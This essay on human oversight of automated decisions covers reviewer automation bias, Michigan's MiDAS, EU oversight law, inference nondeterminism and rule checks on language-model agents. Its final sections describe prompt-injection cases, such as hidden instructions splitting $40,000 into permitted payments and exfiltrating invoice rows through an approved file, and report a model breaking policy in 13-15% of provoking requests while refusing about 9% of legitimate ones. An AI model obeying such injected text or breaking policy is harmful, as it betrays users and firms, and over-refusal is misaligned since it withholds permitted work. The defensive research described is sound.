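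Even experts, however, agree with a machine more as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans for pulmonary embolism. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The drop could mean that they learned the AI was usually right or that they stopped looking as hard. Some of their disagreements were probably mistakes. When radiologists diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, though treatment could have dissolved some clots by then.

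Reviewers have an economic reason to become less attentive. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, argues that motivating workers to inspect carefully becomes more expensive as AI improves, because they realise that a check is unlikely to find anything. Suppose a careful check costs a clerk a dollar's worth of effort and catches 60% of errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the clerk finds an error in 1.2% of checks, so the reward for each error found has to be at least about $83 to make checking worthwhile. If 0.2% are wrong, the reward has to be about $833, far more than the value of a refund on a $60 kettle.

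Explanations do not reliably solve this. Some of the radiologists looking for lung lesions used an AI system that explained its predictions. They followed 82.1% of its correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for the group that saw no explanations, and were more accurate overall. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for the other group. The explanations apparently made them more willing to agree with the AI, which helps as long as the AI is mostly right. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

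### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS, which looked for fraud in benefit claims by comparing claimants' reports with their employers'. Employers reported earnings for a whole quarter, and the software could spread these evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's income over fortnights. When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency collected it from people's wages and tax refunds.

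In 2017 the agency reported on its own review of the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The software made 40,195 of them without staff involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

The agency did not assign cases at random, so the comparison does not show that people halved the error rate. Claimants who answered the questionnaire were presumably more likely to reach a member of staff than those who never saw it, so the two groups probably differed from the start. "Some part" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single step in the process.

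The figures could also understate what staff contributed, because they are shares of only the cases that ended in a finding of fraud. A suspicious claim that an employee checked and cleared would not be among the 22,589. The review therefore does not show what share of the software's errors staff caught, or how often they cleared someone who had committed fraud.

Still, staff took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud. Involving a person did not ensure that anyone found out what the claimant had done. An employee who had only a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire had no more information than the software.

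### Overseeing agents

A refund reviewer looks at one finished decision at a time, but someone overseeing a language-model agent may have to check dozens of steps, each of which looks sensible.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent carried out tasks in a web browser and kept a record of its steps. In one task, participants asked it to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

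The researchers then tested different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent looked up a price without showing that the price was a guess.

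For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the list and linked each item to the evidence for it. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 73%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one, so reviewers' confidence would be a misleading measure of how well the display works.

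For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents every day, 12 of them from one company. The developers rarely followed an agent's work as it happened. Instead, they wrote instructions, agreed a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces beforehand, then checked the result afterwards.

Even then, many did not read all the code. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof the code was right, or skimmed for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. That is reasonable if the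 agents make different mistakes, but if they tend to make the same ones, the developer is double counting, as the radiologists did.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because the systems produce more than anyone can read. But one developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. Interviews can't show how many errors get through either way, but an experiment from October 2026 gives some idea.

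Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants had been told in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). The researchers also traced how far participants got in checking the code in each of these tasks.

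| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Nearly everyone checked something, so a log of their activity would have looked reassuring, but in many tasks they checked the wrong thing. In one task, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

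Participants were usually confident when they failed to fix a defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 such tasks. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent's code had openly failed, but in only one of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second group had only six people. If it holds up, it is a serious problem for routine review, because a good system's decisions almost always follow others that went well. The agent's code was also faulty in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than a firm would tolerate, so reviewers at work see even fewer failures that could keep them alert.

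### When review works

Review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. The radiologists improved when they saw the patient's history, which the AI did not have. In the refund shop, a clerk who sees only the program's reason for a refusal will probably approve the refusal, but could catch the order-date error by opening the courier's tracking page.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about safeguards in general, recommending independent layers so that one can still prevent harm when another fails. A reviewer who reads only the program's summary is not independent of the program. One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the program's decision, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. This takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to do the whole job again.

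Reviewers also need time. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference may be time spent on the repair. Reviewing 10,000 decisions at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, close to a full year's work for one person, but a reviewer given only 30 seconds for each can do little more than sign off.

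Feedback also seems to help. The coding participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of the gain. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though not more frequent.

Ordinary review provides little feedback of this kind. A shop could supply it by adding decisions it already knows to be right or wrong to the reviewer's queue, then revealing the answers. It would have to keep these planted cases from reaching real customers. This would also measure how often the reviewer catches wrong decisions and how often they reverse correct ones. Without those two rates, nobody can tell whether the review does any good.

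Finally, reviewers need a small number of well-chosen cases. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention. They also argue that long reliance on automation erodes reviewers' skills. They recommend rotating reviewers and giving them work that keeps their skills in practice. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiologist study, suggests in the Wharton Human AI Research article that firms could fully automate the cases where the AI is confident and save people's attention for the harder ones.

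Suppose the shop uses this approach to pick out 500 of its 10,000 decisions, and those 500 contain 100 of the 200 errors. The same reviewer, with the same rates as before, catches 60 errors and spoils four good decisions. That leaves 144 errors instead of 178, and the reviewer reads only a twentieth as many decisions. The break-even rate of wrongful reversals also rises from 1.2% to 15%, so the reviewer can wrongly reverse a much larger share of good decisions before the review adds more errors than it removes.

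It is difficult to choose which 500 decisions to review. A statistical formula helps somewhat, because a customer whose estimated probability of abuse is 51% is a more doubtful case than one at 95%. The five-line program gives the customer with the slow parcel the same refusal as someone who is a year late, so the shop has to look for other signs of doubt, such as a customer's objection or two records that disagree. There would still be 100 errors among the 9,500 decisions that nobody reads.

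## What else are people kept in the loop for?

Even if human reviewers caught no more errors than software does, an office might still want people involved in its decisions. Someone who loses a benefit may want an explanation, a hearing, or an official who will answer for the decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. They take no position on how much to automate, but they criticize lawmakers for requiring a person in the loop without deciding what that person is for.

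### One refused claim

Suppose a city's program refuses housing benefit to anyone who had more than $10,000 in the bank on the day they applied. One claimant had $14,000, but an insurer had paid them $12,000 of it the day before to rebuild a kitchen after a fire. The program reads the balance correctly, applies the rule as written, and refuses the claim. Each of the nine roles would involve a different person in this case.

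| Role | Who might fill it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the result | An official who can set the savings limit aside | The insurer's letter and authority to change the decision |
| Keeping the service running | An engineer on duty when the bank's data feed breaks | A way to stop the program and pay claims by hand |
| Justifying the decision | A caseworker who explains the refusal | The rule and the facts behind the result, but no power to change it |
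| Protecting dignity | Someone who meets the claimant and listens | Time, and some way to act on what they hear |
| Bearing responsibility | A named manager | Information, time and the final say |
| Standing in | Anyone whose signature shows that the city did something | A pen |
| Slowing things down | An official who must sign before a refusal takes effect | A delay that the program cannot skip |
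| Keeping a job | A clerk who already works there | Continued employment |
| Helping people use the system | A clerk at the counter | Training in the software and plain language |

Crootof and colleagues divide correction into fixing factual mistakes, adapting a result to someone's circumstances, and countering bias. This claim contains no factual mistake, so a clerk who only checks bank balances would not help. Countering bias takes a different person, because no one can detect it from a single file. An analyst would have to compare thousands of refusals to find out whether the limit often excludes self-employed people, who keep money in their accounts to pay tax.

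Confusing the roles can send a claimant to the wrong person. If the city calls a meeting with the caseworker a review, the claimant will get an accurate explanation but no chance of a different answer. Crootof and colleagues also warn that people often defend a job by claiming that it prevents errors. Protecting jobs may be a respectable aim, but if a city believes its clerks are there to catch errors, it may never consider improving the program instead.

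The argument from dignity has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, letting software make a serious decision about someone reduces that person to data, so having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, has called this view "neo-Luddite". Having a human decide also doesn't guarantee respect, because an official who signs 400 refusals a day without reading them shows claimants no more respect than the program does. In the weak version, the official has to do something for the claimant, such as hear about the fire or let them challenge the result. This version seems better, and the city can at least check whether the official did what it requires.

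People may also accept a decision more readily if a person was involved. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. But their judgments depended far more on whether the data came from a third party or had been collected for that decision. A city that wants claimants to accept its refusals might therefore gain more by changing the data it uses than by adding an official. Acceptance is a doubtful goal, though, since a friendly official can make a bad refusal easier to accept.

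### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better in air traffic control. Machines were better at repetitive work, for example, and people at improvising. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use the name for a trap in which lawmakers add a person to an automated system expecting the strengths of both.

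A caseworker who is good at judging claims independently may make little use of that skill when reviewing a program's decisions. Suppose the city's program wrongly refuses 4% of claims, and a caseworker who judges claims from scratch would miss one wrongful refusal in ten. If the caseworker did as well when reviewing the program's decisions, wrongful refusals would fall to 0.4% of claims. But the caseworker now sees the program's answer first and has a long queue of files. If those conditions lead the caseworker to miss six wrongful refusals in ten, 2.4% of claims will still be wrongly refused.

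People and machines can also mislead each other. In 1979, an instrument at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core. The operators took steps that uncovered the core, which partly melted. They were there partly because people can improvise in an emergency, but they had to improvise from false readings.

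Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, and point to American rules for equipment that stops trains automatically. Designers must give the train's operator enough warning before he or she has to act, and timely feedback on what the equipment did and why. The rules also cover where urgent information goes on the screen. Such detailed regulation is expensive and comes from an industry where failures kill people, so a benefit office may not need all of it. A modest version would be a screen that shows the caseworker the $12,000 deposit and its sender next to the refusal.

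### Room for exceptions

The people who write a rule cannot foresee every case it will apply to. The city set its savings limit to keep benefits from people who can pay their own rent, and probably didn't consider insurance money that is about to go to a builder. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate.

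This argument differs from Meehl's broken-leg case, where an observer overrode a formula to make a better prediction and later events could show who was right. No later event will show whether the city ought to count insurance money as savings. The evidence that people override formulas too often therefore doesn't settle whether officials should be allowed to make exceptions, though it suggests they may make too many.

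The main objection to discretion is that officials will use it inconsistently. If one official waives the limit in 30 out of 100 similar cases and another waives it in five, a claimant's rent depends heavily on which official handles the case. Irrelevant events can also affect decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game.

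American federal sentencing guidelines once bound judges to fixed ranges, to make sentences more uniform. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and judges have since felt increasingly free to ignore them, almost always to give a shorter sentence. That may be merciful, but it brings back some of the variation the guidelines were meant to remove.

The city could reduce inconsistency by turning a recurring exception into a rule, as the refund shop could with recalls. Once an official has disregarded insurance money for one claimant, a programmer can make the program disregard it for everyone. But the next claimant may have sold a car to pay for an operation. Somebody then has to decide whether to treat that money like the insurance money, which depends on what the limit is for. The need for such decisions is the best argument for keeping some discretion, and the official making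 them must be able to give a reason that would also apply to other people.

### Someone to appeal to

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it before someone with the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues connect this to explanation, because people can't answer the official account of their case unless they know what it is. The claimant won't know to send the insurer's letter until they learn that the bank balance caused the refusal. The letter may change the result, but the claimant has an interest in being heard even if it doesn't.

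None of this requires an official to approve every case beforehand. Suppose the program refuses 2,000 claims a month. Checking each refusal for ten minutes would take about 333 hours. If one in ten refused claimants appeals and each appeal takes an hour, the appeals take 200 hours. The official spends six times as long on each appeal as on a routine check, and hears from the claimant, who may have information that the program lacked.

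An appeal is a poor substitute for prior approval if the harm comes before the hearing. A claimant whose rent is due in three weeks gains little from a hearing in three months, unless the city pays provisionally. Some people with good cases will never appeal, because they are ill, discouraged or unaware that they can. In Michigan, many people accused of benefit fraud never saw the questionnaires that the agency sent them. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That is reasonable for a decision that lets the state take money from someone's wages, but it would be excessive for a shop's refusal to refund a kettle, which it can reverse next week.

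Whoever hears an appeal must be able to re-examine the facts and change the result. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who lacks that power and can only answer, "that's all the computer will let me do."

### Taking the blame

A clerk in that position may still get the blame when something goes wrong. M. C. Elish, who has studied accidents involving automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, but in an automated system the nearest person can take the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

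Crootof and colleagues give the example of the *USS John McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Because its new navigation system was prone to errors, the captain ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations unnoticed. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences. The Navy decided to put a modified version on its destroyers, and later chose to replace the touchscreens with physical controls. The captain had real authority over the ship but lacked the information needed to use it safely.

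Some people are formally allowed to overrule a machine but have good reason not to. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs. The company behind it insists that its score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution, so many doctors will probably follow the score even when they disagree with it.

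Managers have an incentive to create crumple zones. In the refund shop, the manager took the blame for half of the program's 50 monthly mistakes but only a tenth of the clerks' mistakes. If having a clerk sign every decision also cut the manager's share of the blame for the program's mistakes to a tenth, the manager would answer for five mistakes a month instead of 25, even if the clerk prevented none. As a fairer test, Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person can legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An official who signs all 2,000 of the city's refusals in a month has under five minutes for each, even with no other work.

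Ben Green (2022) makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines more than forty policies. Green argues that these policies assume reviewers can do a job that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm seem legitimate without fixing it. Green would shift the duty from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show that people can work with it properly. Mitchell and colleagues find a similar gap in the rules for AI agents, which set out what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can.

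Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules that rely on reviewers to spot errors. It applies less to appeals, where the official has new documents and can question the claimant. Even if Green is right about reviewers, a city could still owe the claimant a hearing.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human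 intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This is similar to an appeal, and doesn't require anyone to approve the decision beforehand.

Article 22 covers hand-written rules as well as AI, so it would apply to a European city's savings program. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token signature is not enough to avoid the article.

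The European Commission has proposed dropping the general ban and making automated decisions easier, which AK Europa opposes. By March, a compromise draft in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to have removed that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system safely. The measures must suit the risk, so Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before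 anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed it partly because technical standards were late, there are two starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
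|---|---|
| AI for listed sensitive uses, such as judging who is eligible for essential public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

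Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover the savings program, because the Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The European Commission's *Recital 12* entry does include systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. But if people wrote every rule in a program like Robodebt's, the Act's oversight duty would not apply, however many false debts the program produced. The claimant would have to rely on the GDPR and national law for protection.

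People also disagree about who should make oversight work. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for not requiring organisations that use a system to train overseers or give them authority. The final Act added this requirement in Article 26. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law still focuses on the companies that supply the systems, and does too little about design and context as causes of over-reliance. That seems right for the benefit office, where a warning about automation bias will not reduce the number of files an official has to review.

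## Do fixed rules around a language model make it reliable?

Reviewers miss many of a language-model agent's mistakes, so firms also put fixed rules around the model. These rules can make particular actions impossible, but they don't improve the model's understanding of a customer, and some block a good deal of legitimate work.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. If the first token has a 70% probability of being "refund" and a 30% probability of being "sorry", about three runs in ten will start with "sorry", and every later token depends on the earlier ones. A firm can switch sampling off by setting the model's "temperature"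 to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

Answers can still vary after that. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that kept three digits would add 1,230, 4 and 4 in two ways:

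$$(1{,}230 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1{,}230 + 4 \;\to\; 1{,}230 \qquad\qquad 1{,}230 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1{,}240$$

A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch. When the server is busy, the batch is larger, so the additions happen in a different order and the probabilities change very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher.

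The lab sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and eight had "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

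Whether the original server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input, as with the refund program and the date. The server always gives the same answers to the same batch, but a customer can't see or control which other requests are in it.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a fix of this kind to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Even with the fix, a firm that changes its hardware may get different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips running a model can change its responses. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

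Removing all this variation only makes the model's answers repeatable. If the model gives the wrong answer to "my kettle leaks", it will now give that answer every time. A customer who writes "there's water under my kettle" may get a different answer because the input is different. The five-line refund program avoids this problem only because it never reads the message.

### Three ways to combine a model with rules

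In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides the order of the steps and calls the model only at set points. A shop could handle refunds like this:

1. The code receives the customer's message and looks up the order.
2. The model sorts the message into one of four groups: faulty, unwanted, never arrived, or other.
3. The code sends "other" to a clerk and applies the refund rules to the rest.
4. The model writes a polite reply that states the result.

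The model never chooses a step or uses the payment tool. It can still put a claim in the wrong group, and the code will then apply the wrong rules.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, recommends a similar mixture that it calls "hybrid reasoning". Jayesh Govindarajan, a Salesforce executive, argues that agents need a "deterministic backbone" of data, business logic, workflows and guardrails. He describes an online retailer whose shopping agent can be creative when it recommends products but must be rigid about order status. An Accenture consultant in the same article describes claims systems that let agents pay small reimbursements without approval but require a person to approve those above a threshold. The examples are sensible, but the article gives no error rates for any of them.

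An agent with a fixed check has more freedom, because the model chooses its own steps. The check sits between the agent and its tools. It compares each proposed action with the rules and the current records, then either allows the action or returns a refusal. After a refusal, the agent can try something else.

A firm can also have a model turn its written policy into rules once, and then run the rules without the model. It can use the rules to make decisions directly or as the fixed check on an agent. Rainbird sells such a product. Duez claims that it converts policy documents into executable form in minutes rather than weeks, and argues that this approach is a better foundation for trust than a probabilistic model with guardrails. He gives no figures on how often the converted rules match the policy.

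In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model convert an airline's and a retailer's policies, both from the simulated customer-service test τ²-bench, into rules for checking an agent. Without screening, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked. For example, the retailer's policy required the agent to identify the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. A few automatic tests, such as whether a rule blocks the only tool that could satisfy it, removed all the unworkable rules.

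Tests like that don't show whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. In one trial, a telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. The retail rules also left out the clause about which card a refund may go to, and replaying conversations would not reveal a missing rule. A person would have to compare the rules with the policy clause by clause, which is manageable when there are only five or ten rules.

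### One refund, step by step

Suppose the shop also refunds faulty goods after 30 days, unless the customer damaged them. It lets an agent with a fixed check handle these claims up to $200. On day 50, a customer writes that a $60 kettle leaks and attaches a photo of a crack in its base.

1. The agent reads the message, looks at the photo, finds the order and concludes that the crack is a manufacturing fault.
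2. It proposes a refund of $600, having added a zero.
3. The check intercepts the proposal before it reaches the payment tool. It looks in the shop's own records and finds that the order belongs to this customer, has had no refund, and cost $60. It refuses, and returns the reason that $600 is above both the price and the limit.
4. The agent proposes $60. The check permits it, the payment tool pays, and the shop's records now show a refund, so a second claim for the same kettle will fail.

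The check guarantees that the agent can't issue a single refund above $200, whatever the model writes, as long as every payment goes through the check and the programmer wrote the limit correctly. The guarantee that no refund exceeds the price also depends on the records being right. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) attaches similar conditions to its own check, which has a computer-verified mathematical proof that the running code applies the formal rules exactly. The proof doesn't cover the translation from English into formal rules, so if somebody mistakenly wrote a rule that counted the 30 days from the order date, the check would enforce that rule.

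The check also cannot guarantee that the agent read the photo correctly. The crack may have come from the factory, or the customer may have dropped the kettle. The check accepts "faulty" as a permitted reason, and the shop has no record to compare it with. A programmer could make the check require a photo, but it could confirm only that the customer had attached one. If the agent is wrong, the shop loses $60 even though the claim satisfied every rule. Because of the limit, an agent that wrongly paid 50 claims in a month could cost the shop at most $10,000.

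A check is most useful when the deciding fact is in the records. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an airline agent on a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with a check that read the actual booking handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and those without the check did so in at most one. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe actions that look appropriate and have the user's approval but break company policy because of a fact the agent can't see. A more careful agent would not help there, but a check with access to the missing record could.

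Someone also has to decide what happens when the check itself fails. Reddy and colleagues let the action through if the check crashed, to avoid blocking good actions by accident. Sankar and colleagues' check refuses the action if any fact it needs is missing. Refusing seems better for payments, because a payment is harder to undo than a refusal.

A check can also make repeatable mistakes. Reddy and colleagues compared their checks' refusals with the correct handling of each task and found that the cancellation check was right to refuse in all 161 cases, while the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42.

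### What the checks prevent and what they cost

Several teams have run the same agents on simulated work with and without fixed checks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a check that traces where the data in an outgoing file came from. Each row of the table counts violations differently, so the rows are not comparable. In the last three rows, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read, but the task figures come from runs without an attack.

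| Test | What counts as a violation | Violations, without → with check | Tasks completed, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | A change to a booking that broke policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | A change to an order or account that broke policy | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | A conversation in which a language model, acting as judge, found a violation | 9.7% → 5.6% | 72.7% → 68.9% |
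| Hossain and colleagues, office work (one of two agents) | An attack that led to a forbidden action | 43.3% → 5.0% | 86.7% → 83.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | An attack that reached its goal | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, workplace chat | An attack that reached its goal | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Violations fell in every setting, but the agent lost anywhere from none to most of its useful work. In workplace chat, the rules let the agent write only to people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. But users ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, and the agent has to find the link in the chat. An attacker's link reaches the agent the same way, so a rule that blocks it also blocks the colleague's link. A refund agent pays known customers for recorded orders, so its loss of useful work should be closer to that in banking.

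A check lowers task completion less when its refusals are helpful. When the check built by Sankar and colleagues also returned the broken rule and a hint, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, not clearly different from the 72.7% they completed without a check.

The airline agent completed more tasks with the check, though the gain on a single attempt at each task could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues found a clearer rise on the same airline tasks, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and nearly the same rise when they repeated the experiment. In these tests, a forbidden cancellation makes the agent fail the task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to succeed. But an agent can also pass some of the tasks without changing any bookings. When Yu and colleagues used a different model, the agent with the check succeeded in 117 of 250 runs while making only 28 changes to bookings, so at least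 89 of its successes involved no change.

The 66.3% in the first row depends on a strict reading of the policy. Many of the violations were changes the customer had not separately confirmed. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the figure without the check falls to 36.8% and the figure with it stays at 2.6%. Yu and colleagues work for a company that has not released the system's code, and they wrote the banking and chat policies themselves.

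Most of these agents ran on small open models, but stronger models also break rules in their instructions. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the policy and sent it requests designed to provoke violations. It carried out forbidden actions in 13% to 15% of those cases and refused about 9% of legitimate requests. They then trained a second model to judge each proposed action, and forbidden actions got through in about 8% of cases. That is a useful improvement, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a fixed limit does.

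Enforcing every rule would still leave many tasks wrong. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials that had prohibitions, but got everything right in only 66.8%. Even if a check had blocked every violation and the agent had then completed the task correctly each time, only 75.6% of trials would have been fully correct.

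### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A check that examines one action at a time can approve every step of something the firm forbids. A check that looked only at the amount of each refund would refuse $450 for an armchair but allow three refunds of $150. Similarly, in the banking test, hidden instructions led an agent to send $40,000 in four payments of $10,000, though the user had only asked a question. Each payment passed because the recipient already appeared in the account's history.

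The check in the kettle example would stop the second refund, because it refuses any order that has already had one, but it would also turn away a customer who returns two items from one order separately. A running total avoids this. The check permits a new refund only if

$$\text{earlier refunds on the order} + \text{new refund} \le \$200$$

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Local Allow, Global Deny* with an agent that could share a limited amount of a user's calendar. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent made disclosures that were each permitted but together exceeded what the user had agreed to. Checking whether each action suited the task made no real difference, as the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 runs. Keeping a running total of what the agent had shared prevented every such case and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs.

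Data is harder to add up than money. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the file name looks ordinary. But the agent put the forbidden data in the file several steps earlier.

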